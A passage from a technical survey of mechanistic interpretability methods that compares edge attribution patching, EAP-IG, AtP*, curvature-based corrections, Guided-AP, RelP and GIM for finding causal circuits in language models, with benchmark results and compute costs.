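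One forward pass on each prompt gives the output differences for all components, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every input. Combining them gives all the edge scores. The model runs take about as much compute as four forward passes per prompt pair, whether the model has 32,491 edges or 1.6 million. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. The same estimate works for whole components.

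In the original comparison, Syed and colleagues checked EAP and ACDC against circuits found by hand for the name task, the year-range task and the task of completing Python documentation. EAP separated circuit edges from other edges better on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP did well even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the documentation task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the fitted line suggested that it overestimated them about twofold.

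That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because hand-found circuits can include unnecessary edges and lack important ones. But its idea of running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps is still useful, and gave better results than EAP alone on the documentation task. If EAP reduced GPT-2 small to 1,000 edges, ACDC would need at most 1,000 queries per prompt pair instead of 32,491, but it could not recover any edge that EAP had wrongly dropped.

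### Averaging gradients along a path

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, but patching often makes a large one. Suppose the metric rises with an activation *z* up to a ceiling of 1, so *m*(*z*) = min(*z*, 1). The clean value of *z* is 2 and the counterfactual value is 0. Exact patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the curve is flat at *z* = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the EAP score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, the same as for an edge that has no effect.

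With KL divergence as the metric, the gradients are zero for every edge, because the divergence from the clean output is at its minimum on the clean prompt. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using metrics such as the logit difference.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead measure the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients, an established technique for measuring how much each input token matters. It blends the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens) in *J* steps and averages the gradients:

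$$\hat I_{IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{j}{J}(x - x')}$$

In the example, suppose *z* moves evenly from 0 to 2 as the blend moves from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. With *J* = 5, the method measures the gradient at *z* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. With 100 steps, the score would be −0.98, close to the true effect of −1.

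Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice, which takes about as much compute as 16 forward passes per prompt pair. In a real model, though, blending the inputs changes every component at once, so even an unlimited number of steps would not give the exact effect of patching one edge. EAP-IG's estimation error was not consistently lower than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on all six tasks tested in GPT-2 small, and its top 50 or so edges matched those from exact patching more closely.

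These differences affected faithfulness. In subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed an essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so they could not pass on any information from the clean prompt. EAP-IG avoided both problems. In the name task, EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6, while circuits built from exact edge effects soon passed 0.8.

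EAP and EAP-IG are much faster than ACDC. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, timed ACDC on a single name-task prompt in GPT-2 Large, which has about 811,000 edges. ACDC took around five hours on an Nvidia A100, while EAP and EAP-IG each took less than 10 seconds.

### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) allows a fairer comparison because it evaluates every method on the same prompts with the same test of faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues chose GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC test. Not every model can do every task, so the main comparison covers eleven combinations of model and task.

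The benchmark does not judge a method by a single circuit. It builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarises their faithfulness in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

*C*<sub>*k*</sub> is the circuit that contains a share *k* of the model's edges, and *f* is its faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the harmful edges can outperform the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from matching the model, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Mueller and colleagues choose the edges with the highest positive scores for CPR and the edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

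The table shows CMD for five of the combinations. A dash means that the method was too slow or needed too much memory.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Harder science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
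| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

The version of EAP-IG that blends activations works one layer at a time, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. Mueller and colleagues judged the version that blends inputs best overall. Its advantage over EAP is clearest in CPR. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, EAP scored 0.26, no better than random edges at 0.28, while EAP-IG scored 1.63.

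Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the method is so slow that they had to use fewer prompts. They also point out that, like EAP and EAP-IG, it measures each edge separately and so misses interactions between edges.

A method can have a low CMD even if its very small circuits are unfaithful. The integral gives equal weight to each percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the range. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards, its CMD would still be about 0.015, among the best scores in the table. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying strong negative components, because including these components in a circuit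 lowers its faithfulness.

To measure missed circuit edges directly, which neither summary does, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to do the name task with a known circuit. The best method, EAP-IG with blended activations, ranked a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit 81% of the time. The figure was 73% for EAP, 71% for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 28% for exact edge patching. Even with the best ranking, researchers would therefore need to keep many edges to be confident of including the whole circuit.

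Later entries have improved the scores, mostly by small amounts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One entry averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. It had the highest CPR in the three combinations of task and model it attempted, including 2.43 for the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG. Small differences between the new entries and older methods are unreliable, because the contest scored entries on a private test set but the scores it lists for older methods match Mueller and colleagues' results on the public set.

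Arora and colleagues later tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the model, on the benchmark's five tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. It had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the original benchmark results.

### Turning scores into a circuit

After scoring the edges, the researcher still has to choose which ones to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the highest-scoring edges, but these may not form a path from the input to the output. Hanna and colleagues built their circuits backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit so far, and found that this gave more faithful circuits. Wu and Barez found little difference between the two rules on three GPT-2 small tasks, and building a 300,000-edge circuit backwards in a larger model took 12 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second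 for keeping the highest-scoring edges.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried three improvements to this stage, all starting from EAP-IG scores:

- **Filtering unstable edges.** They rescored the edges on random resamples of the prompts and kept only those whose sign was consistent.
- **Reserving places for helpful edges.** They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores, then chose the rest by absolute score.
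- **Optimising the whole selection.** They used integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

In the name task in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with nonzero average scores changed sign across ten samples. Filtering them out improved CPR but could make CMD much worse. For the name task in Qwen-2.5, filtering raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285 on the validation prompts, which suggests that it discarded edges the model needed. The filter's 95% confidence intervals are also about three times too narrow with ten resamples, because the formula divides the spread between resamples by the square root of their number, even though that spread already estimates the standard error.

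On the test sets, the chosen combinations beat the ordinary backward search in four of six cases for each summary measure. Gains were at most 11% in CPR and 5% in CMD. Nikankin and colleagues observed that integer programming found sets with much higher total scores, but these sets were not much more faithful. Better optimisation of the total score therefore helps little when that score is a poor guide to faithfulness.

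Testing whole circuits helps more. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain the answer to a single exam question in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 386,713 edges. They measured how closely a circuit matched the model on a scale from 0 to 1. With EAP-IG scores from the question alone, a circuit needed about 200,000 edges to reach 0.6, and increasing the number of gradient steps to 1,000 did not help. They then computed edge scores for nine paraphrases of the question, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, ran all ten circuits on the original question and kept the best. This method reached an average of 0.6 with 5,000 edges.

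The best of ten random circuits of that size scored only about 0.2, so luck in picking the best of ten doesn't explain this result. The search took about 14 times as long as ordinary EAP-IG with 20 steps. It finds a small circuit that works, but it may miss some edges that matter. For one name-task prompt, seven circuits of 500 edges, most of them from different wordings, shared only 66 edges.

### When the gradient estimates fail

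Good results on a benchmark do not guarantee good results on a new task. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, make mistakes with closing parentheses in code, such as the three needed after "print(str(str(454". In preliminary tests, EAP and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so the researchers used exact activation patching instead.

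To limit the computation, they patched only the attention heads and kept every MLP intact. CodeLlama-7b has 1,024 heads, so with 350 prompts for each version of the task, this takes about 358,000 patched runs per version. Patching its 131,072 MLP neurons as well would have taken another 46 million. The circuits from exact patching therefore could not show which neurons mattered.

Their other results suggest a possible reason for the difficulty. Many heads and neurons contributed to the prediction, and most of them promoted wrong answers along with the right one. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Such redundancy can make the results of both exact patching and gradient estimates misleading.

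## Gradient screening with exact checks, from AtP* to second-order correction

Gradient estimates can be useful even when they are inaccurate. If they rank most of the important components near the top, a researcher can patch the top-ranked components to measure their effects exactly, then discard the false positives. However, a component with a large effect may get a tiny estimate, so that nobody checks it.

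Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, is the version of EAP that scores whole components. Treat the output metric *m* as a function of one component's activation *a*, with all later components recomputing as usual. Patching changes the activation by δ = *a′* − *a*, where *a′* is the counterfactual value. A Taylor expansion then gives the exact effect as a series:

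$$I = m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \nabla m(a)^{\top}\delta + \text{terms of second order and higher in } \delta$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One backward pass is enough for every component because backpropagation computes the gradient of *m* with respect to every activation as it moves from the metric back to the input. At each step, it uses the chain rule to work out how *m* responds to a value from how it responds to the later values that depend on it. Multiplying each gradient by that component's δ adds almost no compute, so attribution patching needs the same compute as EAP, about four forward passes per prompt pair.

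Gradient screening works only if the metric changes smoothly. The flip rate that Sovrano and colleagues measured in Qwen2-1.5B has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in one coordinate almost never flips an answer. A gradient search for their 38 coordinates would need a substitute such as the logit difference, which might rank some coordinates differently.

The accuracy of the estimates also depends on where the researcher takes the gradient. The exact effect of overwriting a neuron is the same just before and just after its nonlinear function, but the metric is closer to linear in the value after the function. Taking the gradient there requires no extra computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, the median error of the estimates was 35% before the function and 4% after it.

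### Two causes of missed components

Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic study of attribution patching and found two common causes of false negatives. One is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read from. Softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, small changes in its score barely affect it, so the gradient is close to zero.

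Suppose an attention weight is 0.999 and patching a key lowers its score by 10. The weight falls to 0.04, a change of −0.96. The gradient at 0.999 predicts a change of −0.01, which is about 96 times too small. If the head's contribution to the metric is proportional to this weight, the key's estimated effect will be too small by the same factor.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

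Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three largest neuron misses that their repair corrected in Pythia-12B. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which requires heavy cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect effects.

### The repairs and their cost

For saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. The estimate for a query becomes

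$$\hat I = \big(w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial w}$$

where *w* is the list of attention weights that the query produces. In the example above, the formula would use the true change of −0.96 instead of −0.01. Keys are harder because one key affects the weights at every later position. But changing one key changes only one score for each query, and the other weights all grow or shrink in the same proportion. This shortcut keeps the extra compute for all queries and keys below two forward passes.

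Their repair for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers. Each time, it blocks the gradient from passing through one layer, which removes the indirect effects that run through that layer. It then averages the sizes of the estimates:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_{\ell}\big|$$

The divisor is *L* − 1 because blocking a component's own layer removes its whole effect. Suppose the cancelling component is in a model with 36 layers, like Pythia-12B, and its indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.01. Dividing the sum of these estimates by 35 gives 0.038, which is still well below the true effect of 0.10 but nearly four times the original estimate, so the component moves up the ranking.

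AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. GradDrop accounts for most of its compute. On Pythia-12B, GradDrop takes 36 backward passes per prompt pair, which is about as much compute as 72 forward passes, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves this.

### Screening and verification

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to patch first:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching or AtP*.
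2. Rank the components by the size of the estimate.
3. Patch them exactly, one at a time, from the top of the ranking down.
4. Stop when the budget runs out, and rank the patched components by their measured effects.

The AtP* paper judges a method by its cost of verified recall, the number of forward passes needed to find and measure the *k* components with the largest true effects. This equals the forward passes used for the screen plus the rank of the lowest-ranked of those *k* components. If nine of the ten strongest components are at the top of the ranking and the tenth is at position 400, finding the first nine takes nine exact patches, but finding all ten takes 400. A perfect ranking would need *k* patches and no screen.

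Calculating this measure requires patching every component, so it is useful for evaluating a method in past tests but not for deciding when to stop a new search. A long run of small measured effects suggests that the search has found all the large ones, but a badly underestimated component could still be further down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a statistical bound on the largest effect still missed by patching random subsets of the unverified components.

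Scoring all 43,008 coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B on 128 prompts would take about as much compute as 500 forward passes, far less than the 12,800 queries needed to verify a shortlist of 100. Whether that shortlist would include all 38 strong coordinates depends on how well the gradients rank them.

### Results on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the procedure on open Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were MLP neurons in some tests and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in others. They counted each component separately at each token position, so even a seven-token prompt gives Pythia-12B about 5 million neuron components. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token.

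They used three single prompt pairs: the Michael-Ashley pair, a pair that asks which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, and a pair of unrelated text fragments. They also averaged effects over two sets of prompts, one with 120 name pairs and one in which the model chooses between "a" and "an". They measured the true effects with exact patching.

Attribution patching found the strongest components with fewer forward passes than every alternative, including patching in random order, in blocks and in random subsets. AtP* improved on it for single prompt pairs. Gradient screening was only somewhat less effective with the unrelated fragments, so it does not depend on a carefully matched counterfactual. AtP* still missed some of the strongest components, but these misses mattered much less when Kramár and colleagues required it to find only 90% of them, which showed that the missed components were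 a small minority.

The attention repair removed most of the large misses for queries and keys, but it does nothing for neurons. GradDrop's extra backward passes recovered some badly underestimated neurons on single prompt pairs, but they brought little benefit when effects were averaged over many prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so a component missed on one prompt will usually show up on others.

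Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair. For a set of prompts, they recommend only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident about gradients for whole layers, where patching makes a larger change and the model's response is less linear. There are also few enough whole layers to patch each one exactly.

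These results measure how well gradients predict the effect of noising one component at a time. A backup name mover with no effect in the intact model does not count as a miss, because exact patching wouldn't find it either. The tests covered only five prompt settings and no model above 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how often AtP* would miss a component in a much larger model.

### A second-order correction

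Zhang and Wang looked for a way to predict which estimates are wrong. They wrote the error of attribution patching as the next term in the Taylor series plus a remainder:

$$I - \hat I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \|\delta\|^3$$

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation, so it measures curvature. The smoothness constant *L*<sub>3</sub> bounds how fast that curvature can change between *a* and *a′*. The remainder is cubic in δ, so it shrinks faster than the curvature term as the patch gets smaller.

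The curvature in *H* comes from the whole network after the component. A simpler correction would use only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. But Zhang and Wang found that network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting with local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

They argue that earlier repairs such as AtP* fall short for the same reason. However, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original method blocks gradients at each layer in turn. Their comparison with AtP* is therefore weak evidence about the method that Kramár and colleagues tested.

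To flag unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang compare the curvature term with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat I|}$$

A reliability score near zero suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. Adding the curvature term to the estimate gives the corrected value. Computing the curvature term doesn't require the full matrix *H*, which would be enormous. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the gradient's dot product with δ to give *H*δ, a Hessian-vector product (HVP).

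For large patches, one correction may be too crude. The multi-step version divides the path from *a* to *a′* into *K* equal steps and applies the corrected formula to each:

$$\hat I_K = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla m(a_j)^{\top}\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_j)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_j = a + \tfrac{j}{K}\,\delta$$

Each step's remainder shrinks as 1/*K*³, so the bound on the total error over *K* steps shrinks as 1/*K*². In the saturated attention example, the true change was −0.96 and the gradient predicted −0.01. One correction gives −0.06, and five steps give −0.99. The reliability score of 5 would flag the gradient estimate, even though a single correction barely improves it.

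### How accurate the correction is

Zhang and Wang tested models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, mainly on attention heads. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
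| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step correction cut the error by 82% for the name task but by only 8% for recalling facts. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

Zhang and Wang also compared the correction with Integrated Gradients applied to one head at a time. Unlike EAP-IG, this version leaves every other component at its clean value, so with enough steps it should approach the exact effect. With ten backward passes per head, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang report that the correction beat a 35-step version of Integrated Gradients on the Pythia-410M name task, with less than a third of the computation. But the ten-step version had an error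 of 17.3%, lower than both the correction (18.0%) and the 35-step version (18.5%).

That result also casts doubt on the 1/*K*² rate. If step size caused the error, 35 steps should have nearly removed it. The error stays around 18%, so it probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the estimate and the intervention used as the ground truth.

Better estimates improved the recovered circuits. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because its estimate was 4.4 times too small. One correction moved it up to 12th and raised the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%. On the year-range task, the five-step correction raised the overlap for the top five heads from 70% to 83%, but for the top 20 only from 49% to 54%. A researcher using that ranking would still have to check far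 more than 20 heads to find the 20 strongest.

### Whether correcting is cheaper than patching

For one component on one prompt, exact patching takes one forward pass. A single HVP correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, about as much compute as five forward passes, so correcting components individually takes more compute than patching them exactly. Integrated Gradients also takes more compute than exact patching. Zhang and Wang call it infeasible for Llama 3.1 8B because ten steps for each of 1,024 heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of those heads needs 1,024 forward passes per prompt, roughly a thirtieth of the compute.

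Zhang and Wang reduce the cost by computing one HVP for all components together. But this changes what the correction measures. If δ includes the changes in every component, the term for component *i* becomes

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The first part is the correction for patching component *i* alone. The sum contains its interactions with every other component, which the theory for individual effects leaves out. These interactions can be large. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured both for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the name task. For the median head, the root sum of squares of the interaction terms was 77 times the head's own curvature.

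The reported speed and accuracy appear to come from different calculations. On the MIB benchmark, the five-step correction, calculated separately for each edge, beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six model-task combinations. Zhang and Wang report 5.8 seconds for one correction to all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small over 100 examples. Correcting each edge separately would require 3.2 million corrections, so the timing must be for the combined calculation.

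The same problem affects their selective procedure, which screens all components with gradients, flags those with high reliability scores and corrects only the flagged ones. In one test on GPT-2 small, it achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. But the reliability score contains δᵀ*H*δ, the same quantity as the correction. Once a researcher has computed the score, a single correction requires no further computation, so skipping components would save computation only in the multi-step version.

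The score also misses some errors. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and only about a third of those flagged were that inaccurate. For a safety search, exact patching of the same components would give their true effects with less compute.

### Testing the error bound

A valid bound on the remainder would be valuable even if it took a lot of compute. If a component's corrected estimate plus the largest possible remainder were below the threshold τ, the component could not be a miss on that prompt, and no sampling argument would be needed. Such a bound requires knowing *L*<sub>3</sub>, the limit on how fast the curvature changes.

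Zhang and Wang estimated *L*<sub>3</sub> by computing HVPs at three points between the clean and counterfactual activations. The estimate can only be too low, because the curvature might change faster between those points or in a direction they did not test. The actual errors stayed within the resulting bound in 82% of 2,877 cases in GPT-2 small and 95% of 4,152 cases in Gemma-2-2B.

A bound with the true constant would always hold, so the violations show that the estimated constants were too small. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so an 18% failure rate puts about 25 heads per prompt outside their bounds. In Gemma-2-2B, about ten of the 208 heads fall outside. The GPT-2 violations clustered in the first layer, where curvature changes fastest, so a larger safety margin there might help. But scaling up an estimated constant doesn't prove that the bound holds, and three HVPs per head already take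 many times as much compute as patching the head.

### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues instead correct the estimates with exact patches. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the errors having a pattern. On a single prompt, many components' estimates are wrong in the same direction, so measuring a few errors helps to correct the rest. With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, it works as follows:

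1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each.
3. Calculate the median error of these 64 estimates.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effect for every patched neuron and add the median error to every other estimate.

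The method uses 64 patches for the sample, so it can verify fewer of the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues proved that the net reduction in total error equals the benefit of the best possible shift, minus the loss from estimating that shift with a sample, minus the error that the displaced checks would have removed. The sample has to be representative. When they calculated the median from 256 neurons with large estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

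The next table compares methods on the name task for one 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each method's error is the sum of its absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Attribution patching and exact checks | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One HVP correction on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step HVP correction on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
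| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five-step HVPs took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. At the speeds measured on three tasks, patching all 42 layers exactly would take 37 to 88 minutes per prompt on one GPU, so an exhaustive search over neurons on a few prompts is practical for a model of this size.

Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of exact checks alone run for the same time. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The benefit depended on the target error. To reach an error of 1% in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster than exact checks alone on the name task but slower on subject-verb agreement, and it did not reach 1% on factual recall.

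These gains do little to prevent misses. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order, so a neuron that the gradient has badly underestimated keeps the same rank among them. Guided-AP and exact checks alone both found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP's improvement is in the estimates for the many neurons with small effects.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, then used the results to correct the estimated average effects of attention heads on 100 new prompts. For factual recall, the correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. Using the learned errors to choose which heads to patch also gave mixed results. Where this helped, they projected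 that it would take between 900 and 24,000 prompts, depending on the setting, to save as much computation as calibration had used.

This version can also fail to detect false negatives. The calibration patches go to the heads with the largest gradient estimates, and for factual recall they covered only 13% to 18% of heads. A head with a near-zero estimate on every prompt would never get a calibration patch, so an error in its estimate would go undetected. Reserving some of the patches for randomly chosen heads could reveal some of these errors.

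### Changing the backward pass

RelP and GIM keep the low cost of a single backward pass but change how signals travel back through the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The main rules for transformers treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

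- **Layer normalisation:** the factor that rescales the residual stream stays fixed.
- **Activation functions:** each neuron's output is its input times a fixed factor.
- **Attention:** the attention weights stay fixed.
- **Products of two signals:** each signal gets half of the credit.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 name-task pairs in eight models. The largest improvement was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Improvements for attention outputs were smaller. In Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of learned features that were about as faithful as those found by ten-step Integrated Gradients, and it needed only one backward pass.

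A high correlation can still hide a missed component, because a few large effects largely determine the correlation. The attention rule holds the attention weights fixed, so no credit flows back through queries and keys, and a component that only influences where a later head attends would score zero. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing where later heads attend. A search that uses this rule should also include a shortlist from ordinary gradients, ideally with the attention repair from AtP*.

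*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* introduces GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which keeps the gradient through attention but adjusts it for redundancy. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and both carry the same information. If a patch lowers the attention score of one position, softmax moves the weight to the other and the output stays the same. The gradient for each score is

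$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the attention score for position *j*, *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is its weight and *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is the gradient with respect to that weight. If the two positions are equally useful, *g*<sub>*j*</sub> − *g*<sub>*k*</sub> is zero and so is the gradient, even though removing both would change the output. The paper found this kind of self-repair in every input it tested, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average.

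GIM recalculates softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly across positions. Less useful positions then count for more in the sum, so the gradient no longer vanishes. GIM also holds the layer normalisation scale constant and halves the gradients of products, as RelP does. Without halving, a signal that enters both sides of a product is counted twice. If a signal of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but the ordinary gradient attributes 360 to the signal.

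On the MIB benchmark, GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13 across the eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. Its CMD scores were similar to EAP-IG's. Zhang and Wang nevertheless found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, GIM's overlap with the true top five heads was 24%, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

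The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Zhang and Wang compared GIM with the effects of patching one head at a time, but GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting attention scores together. So a redundant component should score higher under GIM than under exact patching.

This makes the usual verification step, patching each component individually, unsuitable for a GIM shortlist. Redundant components would show almost no effect, and the researcher would discard them as false alarms. To confirm that they matter, the researcher has to patch several of them in the same run.

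## How many tests group testing needs

Patching several components in the same run is a group test. Group testing dates from 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed a quicker way to screen US army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood from several men, test the mixture, and test each man separately only if the result was positive.

The basic theory assumes that a pool tests positive exactly when it contains at least one positive item. For patching, the items are the *N* components, the *k* positive items are the causal components, and a pool tests positive if patching it changes the output by at least τ.

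With pools of *s* items, Dorfman's method takes *N*/*s* tests for the pools and at most *ks* more to check the positive ones. The total is smallest when *s* = √(*N*/*k*), which gives 2√(*Nk*) tests. The sweep of Qwen2-1.5B found 38 causal coordinates, so *k* = 100 is a cautious assumption for that model. Dorfman's method would then use pools of about 21 coordinates and need about 4,150 tests, a tenth of the 43,008 it takes to test each coordinate separately.

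### The counting bound

A yes-or-no test has two possible results, so *T* tests can produce at most 2<sup>*T*</sup> different sequences of results. A search that always finds the right set needs a different sequence for each possible set of *k* positives. Therefore

$$T \ge \log_2 \binom{N}{k} \approx k \log_2\frac{N}{k} + 1.44k$$

where the approximation holds if *k* is much smaller than *N*. For *k* = 100, the bound is 1,014 tests for the 43,008 coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B. It is about 2,600 for the 2.7 billion candidates in Chinchilla, which count each neuron separately at every position of a 1,024-token prompt. Chinchilla has about 63,000 times as many candidates but needs only 2.6 times as many tests.

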